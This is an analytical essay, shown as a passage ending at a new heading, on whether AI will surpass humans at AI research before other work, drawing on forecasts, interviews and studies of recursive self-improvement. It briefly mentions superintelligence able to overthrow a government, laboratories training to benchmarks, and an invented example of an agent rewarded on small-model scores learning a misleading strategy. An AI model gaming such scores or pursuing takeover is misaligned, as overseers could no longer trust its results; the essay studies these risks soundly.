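AI Impacts, a research group, has looked at whether AI is likely to improve suddenly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work about as well as people. It measures a sudden improvement, or discontinuity, by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, first published in 2018, finds that large discontinuities are very rare in technology as a whole. AI Impacts isn't convinced by any of the reasons for treating AGI as an exception. One of those reasons is the feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI. AI Impacts replies that such loops are common and very rarely go fast and far enough to dominate everything else.

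*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 technological trends for sudden jumps. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons. Neither of the two AI trends in the sample, chess and image labelling, had a substantial jump. Grace nevertheless concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought.

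The odds these data imply for AI depend on whether we count by years or by progress. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large jump each year, or about 1% over ten years. But some of the trends include long periods when very little happened. The tallest buildings, for example, took seven thousand years to grow from five metres to thirteen. Counted by progress, about 14% of the average trend came in large jumps. That figure is the better guide for a field moving as fast as AI, though it is probably too high, because the researchers picked many of the trends in the hope of finding jumps.

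*A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and gives a rough estimate that about 4 of the 12 would hold up on closer inspection. That is 8% of technologies, compared with 32% of Grace's trends. Both figures cover a technology's whole history, so the chance of a jump at one particular point, such as when AI overtakes human researchers, must be lower.

One of Grace's cases shows how steady progress can still produce a jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed that the fastest ocean liners averaged in 1909. Aeroplanes then got faster every year, but this had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic because none of them could fly that far. When one managed it in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. A similar jump could happen in AI research if AI got steadily faster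 at writing code and running experiments, but made too many mistakes to work unsupervised until it was already much faster than people.

In its discussion of uneven skills, AI Impacts answers this kind of argument mainly by saying that a new technology rarely has to replace people all at once. Drivers already use computers to find the way, so self-driving cars won't bring a sudden jump in navigation. This is the same point as Christiano's premise 4. AI Impacts concedes that it doesn't cover every skill, since a human driver can't use a computer's very fast reactions. In AI research, people can easily use an AI's knowledge of programming, but they can't fully use its speed if they have to check each step. A jump in the pace of research is therefore more plausible than a jump in its quality.

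There is also an economic reason to expect few surprises. Suppose a gun became a hundred times as useful once its bullets went slightly faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, and value for money would hardly jump. AI Impacts offers nuclear weapons as a possible example. Kilogram for kilogram, the first ones were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, while earlier explosives had never been much more than twice as powerful. But it isn't clear that nuclear weapons produced explosions more cheaply. AI companies likewise have good reason to pay for research help that is only slightly better than what they have, which should make progress towards human-level AI research more gradual.

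All this work is about jumps in AI progress, but AI could become better at AI R&D than at other work without a jump. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, distinguished two ideas that people tend to confuse. In a "sudden emergence", AI of little consequence gives way abruptly to AGI. In an "explosive aftermath", AI improves extremely fast once AGI exists. Garfinkel considered sudden emergence the less likely of the two. Without either, AI could still overtake researchers years before accountants through smooth progress at both kinds of work. An explosive aftermath could also follow even if AI R&D were the last kind of work that AI mastered.

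Grace and Garfinkel therefore give real support to premise 4 and very little to premise 3. But their work suggests where to look for a lead. If progress is usually smooth, an AI that will overtake researchers first should already be closer to matching them than to matching people in other jobs, and tests should be able to detect this.

### Thresholds in science

Soares replied to Christiano that self-improvement wasn't their main disagreement. Humans crossed some threshold that chimpanzees didn't, and Soares expected AI to cross a similar one, after which its abilities would increase sharply. An AI's ability to improve itself might be another threshold. The threshold that came first was the one that mattered, and Soares doubted that it would be self-improvement, given the kind of models that developers now build. He also guessed that he and Yudkowsky had sometimes failed to distinguish the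 two thresholds.

Bensinger gave several reasons to expect thresholds in science. Scientists often come to understand many things at once, founding a new field creates something where there was nothing, and one discovery can lead to many others. Bensinger's most important reason was that the same human abilities turned out to be enough for astrophysics, biochemistry and economics, without the brain evolving a separate part for each. People developed all of these sciences within a few centuries. So an AI that can do one science should have most of what it needs for the rest. Bensinger would be extremely surprised by a method that could produce an AI as good as human astrophysicists but not one as good as human biochemists.

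If this is right, it gives a reason to expect sudden change in many fields, and it weakens the case that AI R&D will lead. Suppose forty of the hundred kinds of work are sciences, and AI surpasses people at all forty within six months of crossing a single threshold. If AI R&D is one of the forty, it can't lead any of the others by more than six months. AI might still surpass people at AI R&D well before or well after office work, but Bensinger's reasons don't favour either. Soares and Christiano disagreed a great deal about how abruptly AI would arrive, but much less about whether AI research would come first.

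The evidence for a single threshold is also thin. A few centuries is a very short time in evolution, but a long time compared with the years or months that separate AI's crossing dates. AI Impacts observes that evolution wasn't selecting for the things people now do so much better than chimpanzees, such as building rockets. A process that had aimed at those abilities, as AI developers aim at the abilities they want, might well have first produced creatures a little worse at them than humans.

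The board game Go is a better example for someone who expects a lead, because there one narrow skill jumped by itself. Yudkowsky pointed out that in about two years Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. Christiano looked up the ratings and found that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year before the jump. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which was 16 years of normal progress in five. After allowing for better hardware and other complications, he thought AlphaZero was probably about ten years ahead of the trend.

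He put this down to how little anyone had previously invested in Go. In his view, big jumps mostly happen in areas that haven't had much attention, and they become rarer as a field turns into an industry. AI research is now a very large industry. But a commenter on the 2021 discussion argued that a single field can move in bursts even while the average of a thousand fields rises smoothly, and AI research is a single field. Bursts make it harder to predict when AI will pass the human level at AI research, but they don't make an early date more likely than a late one, since AI could just as well jump ahead at accounting while it was stuck on AI research.

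### When the default stops applying

The weak point of Christiano's argument is the phrase "without special information" in premise 3. Someone who knows nothing about any of the jobs on a list of 100 can reasonably assume a random order. But people know a lot about AI research, and each relevant fact changes the odds.

Suppose AI R&D and nine other kinds of work share a feature that makes each of them three times as likely as any kind without it to be the next that AI masters. The chance that AI R&D is among the first five then rises from 5% to about 12%. If the feature guaranteed that all ten would come first, the chance would be 50%. If we knew that five other kinds of work were sure to come before AI R&D, the chance would be zero.

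The kinds of work on the list aren't independent either. AI research has a lot in common with software engineering, so an early date for one makes an early date for the other more likely. Christiano's observation about the coding systems of 2022 was useful for this reason, but newer evidence can overturn it.

The default still matters, because it determines how strong the evidence for a lead has to be. To reach even odds, someone who starts with a 5% chance that AI R&D is among the first five kinds of work needs evidence 19 times as likely if that is true as if it is false. Someone who starts with a 25% chance of the weaker claim that it is in the first 15%, as in the even split of Christiano's range, needs evidence only three times as likely, which a few solid facts about AI research could provide.

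Christiano wanted his view to be open to checking, and in the 2022 comment he made several predictions:

- AI that automates AI research will write programs and run experiments in much the way people do, with a lot of human oversight. Compared with people, it will work in a fairly "dumb" way, by trying many things and taking small steps.
- AI will generally become more useful at a continuous rate, and trends in economically important uses will be fairly smooth.
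- By the time AI doubles the pace of AI R&D, technically similar systems will be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields. His median guess was about $1 trillion.
- At that point, standard benchmarks will still be a meaningful way to measure the pace of AI R&D.
- The most powerful systems will come from large laboratories with computing budgets of at least hundreds of millions of dollars. New ideas about how to use large models will cut the computing needed for an impressive result by a factor of 2 or perhaps 10, rather than 100.
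- Most progress will come from bigger models, better data and training goals, steady improvements to architecture and optimization, and better ways of combining models into teams. He was less sure of this one and gave it about 50%.

Soares didn't offer rival figures, and said it was easier to predict how a particular system had done on a particular task than what the whole field would achieve.

Only the prediction about $1 trillion compares AI R&D directly with other work. If AI doubled the pace of AI research while still earning very little elsewhere, that would be evidence that it is better at AI research. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because slow adoption elsewhere could produce the same pattern even if AI were equally good at both. AI companies can start using a new model the day it is ready, while a hospital or a bank may take years.

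## What makes AI research easier for AI than most other work?

Christiano's default applies only when we lack specific knowledge, and several facts about AI research suggest that AI should master it early. But some of the advantages people mention are general features of AI that would help it just as much in other jobs.

### Advantages that apply to all mental work

Kaj Sotala in 2012 and Bostrom in 2014 both listed advantages that digital minds would have over human ones. A digital mind can think faster than a brain, copy itself, read more than any person could and work without rest. Current systems already have these advantages on a large scale. In September 2026 OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics with 10,000 agents, which worked for 88 hours and used 130 billion tokens (the words and fragments of words that a language model reads and writes). In *Noam Brown*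 (2026), an interview with the OpenAI researcher, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares this to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years.

If speed and copying made AI ten times as productive at every desk job, AI would overtake people sooner, but the order in which it overtook them at different jobs would stay the same. Speed and copying are a reason to expect AI to be better at AI research than at other work only if they help more with AI research.

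Copying an AI probably helps AI research more than most work, because researchers can easily check many attempts. Suppose an agent's idea for speeding up training has a 2% chance of working. If a hundred copies each try a different idea, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and researchers can find out which one with a test run. A barrister could have a hundred copies each write a closing speech, but the jury will hear only one, and nobody can find out beforehand which would win. If each speech had a 2% chance of winning, choosing one at random would still give the barrister a 2% chance.

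AI's tirelessness should also help, because AI research is mostly a grind for small and medium-sized gains, according to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. It cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that these gains add up to roughly a fourfold improvement in efficiency each year at a single laboratory. Wide reading helps legal research just as much as AI research. Speed may help least, because an agent that thinks quickly still has to wait for its training runs. Copying also has a drawback. Brown says a team of agents is less efficient than a single agent because no member has all the context.

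### Results that a computer can score

Hyperdimensional argues that much of AI research is software engineering. Like other desk work, it doesn't require a robot body, and its results also appear on the computer. By contrast, a scientist can plan a drug trial at a desk but then has to wait to see whether the patients get better.

The most basic score in AI research is a language model's loss on text that was not in its training data. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every token that could come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss is the average of −ln p over the passage. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 2.08, and one that always gives it 1/4 has a loss of 1.39. Researchers often convert loss to perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. These two models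 have perplexities of 8 and 4, the same as if they were choosing among eight or four equally likely tokens.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool. Researchers can use it, for example, to compare models from different years and to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. OpenAI recently published the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same unseen material from its own codebase. According to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. A law firm has no comparable way to measure whether its advice has improved over the past four years.

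Loss doesn't capture all of a model's capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. For that stage researchers need other measures, such as benchmarks. Some parts of AI research have a very simple score. One example is the design of kernels, the code that maps operations such as matrix multiplication onto a particular chip. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes in *Automating AI Research* that kernel design is unusually well suited to AI because the results are easy to verify.

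Good scores could produce a lead in two ways. An agent can try many changes as it works and keep the ones that improve the score, and developers can use the same scores to train the agent by reinforcement learning. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that reinforcement learning could bring language models to expert human performance "given the right feedback loop", but that so far this had been shown conclusively only in mathematics and competitive programming.

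The second way depends on how far the training carries over to other tasks. If practice on scored tasks also made AI better at tasks nobody can score, AI research would lose some of its advantage. Brown thinks the training does carry over, and in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* he cites as evidence Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. Reed (2026) doubts it in *The Goodhart Singularity*, citing Mechanize, a company that makes training exercises for AI. Mechanize says each exercise takes one engineer about a week and is meant to fix one observed failure in a model. Reed argues that if the training carried over well, AI companies would have demonstrated it by now. Deep Research does show that some of the skill carries over, but one product isn't enough to show that AI improves as fast at writing reports as at programming.

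### Trials, records and experts

AI researchers can run the same experiment twice with only one thing changed, whereas a business can't launch the same product twice in the same market. The choice of what to change can sometimes be automated, as it was in early programs that searched for better neural network designs. Clark observes that many research tasks, such as cleaning data or launching an experiment, take a person only a few hours, and agents can already work alone for that long.

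AI also has plenty of code to learn from, which Reed says matters more than the sheer amount of text. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of the steps involved. An AI can learn to write convincing strategy tips for the board game Dominion, for example, without becoming good at playing it. With code, the text is the work itself, so a model that learns to predict code is learning to program. Reed says there is no equivalent of GitHub, the main website for sharing code, for closing an investment deal. Reed guesses that without the internet, bringing AI to its current level in coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour.

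This argument is stronger for programming than for research. Published papers describe the experiments that succeeded and usually leave out the abandoned ones and the reasons for trying one idea before another. But laboratories have private records of those decisions. Anthropic, for instance, has searched its researchers' sessions with its coding agent for moments when someone pursued the wrong lead. Other companies can't easily get such records. Hospitals and banks also have private records of their own work, but AI developers can't easily get those.

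The people who build AI are also experts in AI research, so they can recognise a bad answer and write a training exercise to correct it. To do the same for tax law, they would have to hire tax lawyers and work out whether those lawyers were right.

Finally, an AI laboratory can use its own results without waiting for approval from a customer or regulator, and this early use shows developers where a model fails. Anthropic has a Claude model judge whether its coding agent completed each task without needing correction, so the company can find failures in its own work and train its models to avoid them. To learn as much about failures in a hospital, the company would need the hospital to adopt the system and share its data.

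### Which other jobs have the same features?

The entries in this table are rough judgements, but they show how much AI research has in common with ordinary software engineering.

| Feature | Business software | Bookkeeping | Planning drug trials | AI R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results appear in the computer | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes |
| A program can score the results quickly | Often | Partly | No | Often, at small scale |
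| Workers can repeat a trial with one change | Often | Rarely useful | Only with new patients | Yes, if they can afford it |
| Public text contains the work itself | Yes, in huge amounts | Little | Little | The code, but few of the decisions |
| AI developers are experts in it | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Developers can use the results without outside approval | For their own software | Only for their own accounts | No | Mostly |

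AI research and business software both do well on nearly every row. That is good reason to expect AI to become good at AI R&D before bookkeeping or drug trials, but little reason to expect it to do so before software engineering. If anything, software engineering should come first, because its tests take fewer resources to run.

These features also describe the engineering side of AI research better than the rest of it. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) fully expects AI to surpass people within a few years at the engineering needed to run models across many chips. That would make experiments far easier, but Lambert doesn't expect it to make the models dramatically different in nature. AI could therefore lead in building and running experiments without leading in AI R&D as a whole.

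### A lead by choice

AI might also become good at AI research early simply because its developers want it to. They have been quite open about this:

- OpenAI set itself the goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. Hyperdimensional reports that the company envisioned hundreds of thousands of them, followed a little over a year later by a fully automated research workforce.
- When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, its researcher Sébastien Bubeck said that the model foreshadowed a loop in which each model helps to generate training data for the next, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.
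- Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves algorithms, in May 2025. Among its uses was the training of the models it runs on.
- Anthropic has published work on automating research into AI safety. Google DeepMind, which Clark considers the most cautious of the three, says that such automation should happen when it is feasible.
- Two startups, Recursive Superintelligence and Mirendil, exist to automate AI research, and the first has raised $500 million.

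These are statements of intent, so they don't show that AI is good at the work. But they do mean that AI R&D is a deliberate target. Reed thinks the industry used to pursue general intelligence and has in recent years narrowed its aim to coding and AI research.

In 2022, Christiano predicted a less lopsided outcome. He expected that by the time AI could do remarkable things in other fields, AI R&D would be an extremely important part of the economy, and so would take up a large but not overwhelmingly dominant share of AI's work, talented graduates and venture capital. He may still be right about how the world uses AI. But he was describing where people would apply systems that were already capable, and laboratories have to choose what to train for well before that. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) puts information technology at 1% of the economy and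 well-defined coding tasks at a small fraction of that. A laboratory that trained its models in proportion to the size of each industry would spend very little on coding.

A lead that comes from investment could disappear if the investment moved elsewhere. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that laboratories treat popular benchmarks as training goals, so the ones AI solves within 18 months of release are not really unseen tests. If laboratories put the same effort into a set of accounting problems with checkable answers, AI would probably improve quickly at those too. This would be harder for work that nobody can score.

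The two explanations are hard to separate in practice. Laboratories choose to automate AI research partly because they can score it easily and already employ the experts. They also hope that better AI research will improve AI at everything else, a motive they don't have for automating bookkeeping.

### Patel's comparison with mathematics

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics that AI is best at. Earlier in 2026 he would have guessed that superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, in large part because of AI's progress in mathematics, he thought AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months.

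Patel accepts Toby Ord's observation that AI has begun to automate proof but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. This is a serious limitation in mathematics, since mathematicians mostly want to understand things, and the idea of group theory matters more to them than the answer to one more puzzle. Patel thinks AI laboratories care more about finding training methods that work than about understanding them, and deep learning has made fifteen years of progress without much new theory. Solving well-defined problems, such as testing a long list of possible improvements, would therefore be very valuable in AI research, even though working through random conjectures is not worth much in mathematics.

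According to Patel, AI is good at AI research because it is extremely persistent and can connect ideas from many neighbouring fields. His example is the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, published in 2017. Earlier language models mostly read text one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the one before. Researchers had already added attention to some of them, which let the model draw directly on any relevant earlier word. The transformer kept attention and dropped the word-by-word reading, so a model could train on a whole passage at once. Patel says many researchers had already seen that attention could help with parallel training and longer texts. Douglas has a half-finished blog post on how someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

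Clark, by contrast, counts the transformer among the rare ideas that changed the field, and says most progress comes from making a system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. He doesn't think AI can yet invent radically new ideas, but he expects it could still improve itself without them, only more slowly. If Patel is right, even one of the field's great inventions came partly from combining known parts and testing the result. But the right combination is easier to pick out in hindsight, because in 2015 researchers could have combined known parts in many other ways, most of which would have led nowhere.

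AI research is also harder to verify than mathematics, which weakens the comparison between them. A correct proof stays correct, and a computer can check it with certainty. But the results of a training experiment vary from run to run, and an improvement to a small model may disappear in a large one. An AI that tried thousands of small changes would find some that looked good only by luck, so it would need to repeat its best results at a larger scale. AI research is still much easier to verify than management or diplomacy.

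Patel says AI is currently worse than people at almost everything, but he expects it to excel at AI research first and then use that skill to become generally capable. The lead would be short, because he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. Christiano now forecasts even shorter timelines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes a summary in which Christiano gives a one-in-three chance, without any slowdown, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. On such a schedule, no kind of computer work could lead the others for very long.

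### Who defines the score?

Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the hard part. Before an AI can improve a score, someone has to define one that the AI can't exploit. Wu argued that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into precise ones that are safe to optimize, and that this takes suitable data and training environments. The danger is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

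Patel replied that good measures already exist. In pretraining, he said, loss on unseen text is what researchers are trying to improve. He suggested other measures that would suit any kind of AI, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it can solve, or how fast it could work out general relativity if it had read nothing written after 1700. He also argued that real breakthroughs show up on many measures at once. The transformer's inventors wanted to improve translation, but it also proved good at predicting text and generating images. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are now useful in many fields beyond the school mathematics and simple programming on which developers first tested them.

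This answer is good for general learning methods but less convincing for particular skills. Reed cites a finding about SWE-bench, a test in which AI repairs real software. The people who maintain the software would have rejected almost half of the repairs that passed the automatic grading, even though programming has some of the best automatic tests of any field. An AI researcher that relied on the automatic grade would overestimate its progress.

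### Does progress come from data or from architecture?

Wu had also asked where the necessary data would come from. Patel answered by citing a study he and others had just done, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text to see whether better recipes or better text explained more of the improvement.

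The models had learned from different text, so their losses couldn't be compared. They were instead scored on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Each gain was measured by how much less computing a newer method needed to reach the same score.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Reduction in computing needed | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 times | 1.51 times |
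| Better model recipe | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Both together | About 15 times | 1.57 times |

Data explained about three times as much of the gain as the recipes did. The combined gain was well below the 44 times that multiplying the two would give, so the figures don't divide progress neatly into two parts. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* had reached a similar conclusion about data in 2025 from experience in the field, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also says that better data might account for most progress in AI software.

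Patel thinks this supports the view that AI will be better at AI research than at other work, because AI researchers could improve the data without experts in other subjects. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that enough Reddit users had approved of. By 2025 researchers were training a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, noted that automated researchers could test many such improvements by training models on different data and comparing the results.

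The study supports this only in part. Patel said the main improvements were better filtering and better synthetic data, meaning text that AI generates for training. But the study didn't investigate ways to generate synthetic data, and most of its collections were selections from the same archive of web pages. It also didn't test data written by human experts, for which a laboratory would most need people from other fields.

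The models were also tiny by current standards. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit more from carefully chosen text. Many of the best ideas about model design made larger training runs possible by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and a small experiment can't measure that benefit. The study also left out reinforcement learning, which produced much of the progress of the past two years.

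Some of its results illustrate Wu's objection. One of the text collections, the Pile, includes medical papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents. Models trained on it scored much lower on OLMES than models trained on the simpler 2019 collection, probably because OLMES mostly tests the kind of English found on ordinary web pages. An automated researcher told to maximize that score would have discarded the scientific, legal and programming text. One of the newer model recipes also did worse than the 2019 recipe on OLMES at the largest size tested, but it had lower loss on unseen text, so someone still had to decide which result to believe.

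## What makes AI research harder for AI than most other work?

Even an AI as skilled as the best human researcher would have to wait for its experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists slow training runs and limited computing power among the things that could hold back progress. These limits apply to people and AI alike, so they are no reason to expect AI to be worse than people at research. Other obstacles affect skill itself by making AI research harder to learn than office work or ordinary programming.

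AI researchers mention both kinds. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited, in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and five were elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. They raised computing power more often than any other limit, in 11 interviews. But fifteen of the researchers also distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. The eight researchers Owen interviewed for Epoch AI in 2024 had made much the same distinction.

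The interviewers looked for people who had published on the subject or taken part in related workshops, and asked them to recommend others. Because the sample wasn't random, the counts are a better guide to the reasons researchers give than to how common each view is.

### Research taste

Research taste is skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that research ideas have a "long tail", in which most are mediocre and a few matter enormously. Experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart, and a model trained on researchers' writing tends to learn what is typical rather than exceptional. Two other participants thought AI would easily produce ideas but have difficulty throwing out the bad ones.

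AI research offers far fewer examples of good judgement to learn from than most office work does. A bookkeeper usually finds out within weeks whether an entry was right, and a large company makes thousands of entries a day. It can take years to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing, and few people have a record of choosing well. Tom Davidson of Forethought told Transformer in 2025 that there might be only "double digits" of top researchers behind the biggest innovations. If fifty such people had each backed five major ideas a year for ten years, there would be 2,500 examples, many without a clear outcome. A coding agent can practise on 2,500 scored exercises in a single round of training.

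Even good reasoning about a research direction can lead to the wrong answer. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, recalled that people in OpenAI's early days suspected that predicting the next word would never produce intelligence. They reasoned that the interesting parts of a text make up so little of the loss that noise would drown them out, but this turned out to be wrong. His recollection appears in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?", meaning recursive self-improvement), 张's Chinese account of Patel's September 2026 conversation *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*.

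O'Neill used the same episode to distinguish research that works toward a clear, existing target from research whose target nobody can specify in advance. DeepMind had hoped to solve intelligence through games, while OpenAI's Alec Radford chose instead to predict the next token in huge amounts of text. O'Neill attributed that choice to intuition, because optimizing game scores would never have led to it.

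But people are bad at this too, and AI only has to match them. If OpenAI's staff could misjudge next-word prediction, the human standard for research taste is not very high. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were sometimes better than experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed and which next steps were worth taking. This is the sorting problem the two participants worried about. Sorting ideas doesn't cover leaps like Radford's, but most researchers never make such a leap, so AI could match a typical researcher at a leading laboratory without being able to make one.

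Models still seem to be weak at research taste. Schulman told Patel that they hold research back wherever their judgement is worse than a person's or they can't check their own work well enough. He said each new model amazes people but starts to feel dumb after a month or so. In September 2026, people at OpenAI were still setting the research priorities and judging which ideas and results to pursue, although a company might keep those decisions for its staff out of caution as well as necessity.

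An agent could develop research taste by practising on thousands of small experiments that each take minutes. This would work only if the lessons it learns from them also apply to large experiments.

### When a small experiment misleads

In an invented example, an agent is looking for a better way to choose training text. The developers have 4 trillion tokens, and the agent proposes a filter that keeps only the clearest 2%, or 80 billion. Each model trains on 20 tokens per weight. The computing needed for a run is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a model ten times as large trains on ten times as many tokens and needs about a hundred times as much computing.

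| Weights in the model | Cost of one run | Tokens the run needs | Times it reads the filtered text | Loss with all the text | Loss with the filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $2 | 2 billion | 0.025 | 3.50 | 3.40 |
| 1 billion | $200 | 20 billion | 0.25 | 2.90 | 2.83 |
| 10 billion | $20,000 | 200 billion | 2.5 | 2.45 | 2.43 |
| 100 billion | $2 million | 2 trillion | 25 | 2.10 | 2.25 |

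The filter suits the smallest model, which has little capacity. The largest model could also have learned from the 98% of the data that the filter removes. With the filter, it trains on the same passages 25 times, and after the first few times it mostly memorizes them.

Suppose the developers train the agent by reinforcement learning and reward it for lowering the loss of the smallest model. A loose filter lowers that loss by 0.04 and the strict one by 0.10, so training strengthens whatever led the agent to choose the strict one. After thousands of trials, the agent has learned to filter as strictly as it can. It has become very good at choosing text for small models but worse at choosing it for large ones. Repeating the small run a hundred times would not have revealed the problem, because the measurements were all correct.

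The developers could reward the agent for results on the largest model instead, but each reward would then take as much compute as a million of the smallest runs. Companies also tend to change many things at once in a large run, so the developers couldn't tell which change caused a disappointing result.

Ordinary work rarely has this problem to the same degree. A bookkeeping method that works for a hundred invoices will usually work for ten thousand. Software can fail when it gets too many users, but programmers can test for this cheaply by simulating the users.

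A better reward would partly solve this problem. The three smaller runs together cost about 1% as much as the largest, and across them the benefit of the filter shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07 to 0.02. An agent rewarded for predicting the largest run's result from the smaller ones would learn to distrust a gain that shrinks like this. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research could improve the methods. They also accept that cheap experiments may reveal little about the largest models, and say nobody has the data to settle the question.

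Extrapolating from small models fails when a problem appears only at full size. If the filter had kept 10% of the text, or 400 billion tokens, none of the three smaller models would have trained on any passage twice, and the gain might have looked steady. But the largest model would have trained on everything five times. An agent could have predicted this by dividing the largest model's training tokens by the 400 billion available, but only if it had thought about why the filter helped. Understanding why a method works can replace an expensive experiment, so rewarding an agent only for small-scale scores is a poor way to teach it research.

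Real cases are often milder. Muon sped up small models straight away, and needed changes before it suited large ones.

### Know-how that never reached the public

Much of what researchers know about training large models exists only inside a few companies. This makes the more senior parts of the job hard both to learn and to test. Toner and colleagues divide AI research into four levels of increasing difficulty: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. As of their January 2026 report, they knew of no benchmarks for the last two. A realistic test would need a laboratory's code, datasets and records of past experiments. Companies keep these private, and a model may already have been trained on any that are public.

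However, the leading companies own the records of this know-how, and Chan and colleagues call the companies' data on their own work unmatched. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to expect AI to be worse at AI research in universities and startups, but not in the leading companies, where most of the automation is happening.

Records don't contain everything, though. They usually don't show what would have happened if a team had chosen a different experiment. A new employee also learns a lot by working at a company for six months, which current models can't do well. According to 张's account, O'Neill said that after several hundred small updates a model begins to lose general abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting but also adds little new knowledge. This obstacle applies to most skilled jobs, since even a bookkeeper needs to learn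 a particular firm's habits. It matters more in AI research only to the extent that methods there change faster.

### A target that moves

Research gets harder as problems are solved, whereas a tax return doesn't get harder because AI completed last year's. Once a research problem is solved, it is no longer part of the job, and whoever comes next has to find a further improvement after the easiest ones have been found.

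Chan and colleagues note that chip design, agriculture and drug development have all needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. But harder problems slow people down too, so they delay the date when AI overtakes human researchers only if they are the kind of problem that AI handles worse than people do.

Some experts expect this. Toner and colleagues based their report on a closed workshop, held over a day and a half in July 2025, with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They found that participants often misunderstood one another because they had different views of how automation would go, and they described four of these views.

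| Picture | AI's skill at AI research | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Grows to cover the whole job | Faster and faster |
| Fizzle | Covers more and more of the job | Levels off fairly early |
| Amdahl's law | Never covers certain tasks | Limited by those tasks |
| Expanding pie | Covers the old tasks, but new ones keep appearing | Possibly very fast, with people still central |

Amdahl's law is a rule from computing that speeding up some parts of a system helps less and less, because the remaining parts limit the speed of the whole. Explosion and fizzle differ mainly in how much progress AI's work produces. Only the last two scenarios include a lasting obstacle to skill, and only the expanding pie depends on a target that keeps changing.

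O'Neill gave Patel a version of the expanding pie argument. Computer chips improved smoothly for decades, but only because people kept inventing new approaches when old ones ran out. Language models followed a similar pattern when the gains from pretraining shrank and reinforcement learning took over. O'Neill wasn't sure that AI trained by today's methods could find the next such invention. Patel asked whether it would be harder than every breakthrough since 2012. According to 张, O'Neill answered that anyone who knew how hard it would be would almost be able to make the invention.

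Patel thought it would be strange if the progress of the past fourteen years stopped just short of the level of human researchers, and Millidge agreed. It would be a coincidence, since nothing about today's methods ties their limit to human ability. But the question is also about timing. If people took three years to find the missing invention, AI would have time to match bookkeepers and lawyers first.

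Toner and colleagues suggest that one way to find out is to watch what human researchers do as AI takes over their old tasks. If they keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do, the range of work that AI research requires is growing.

### Making many changes work together

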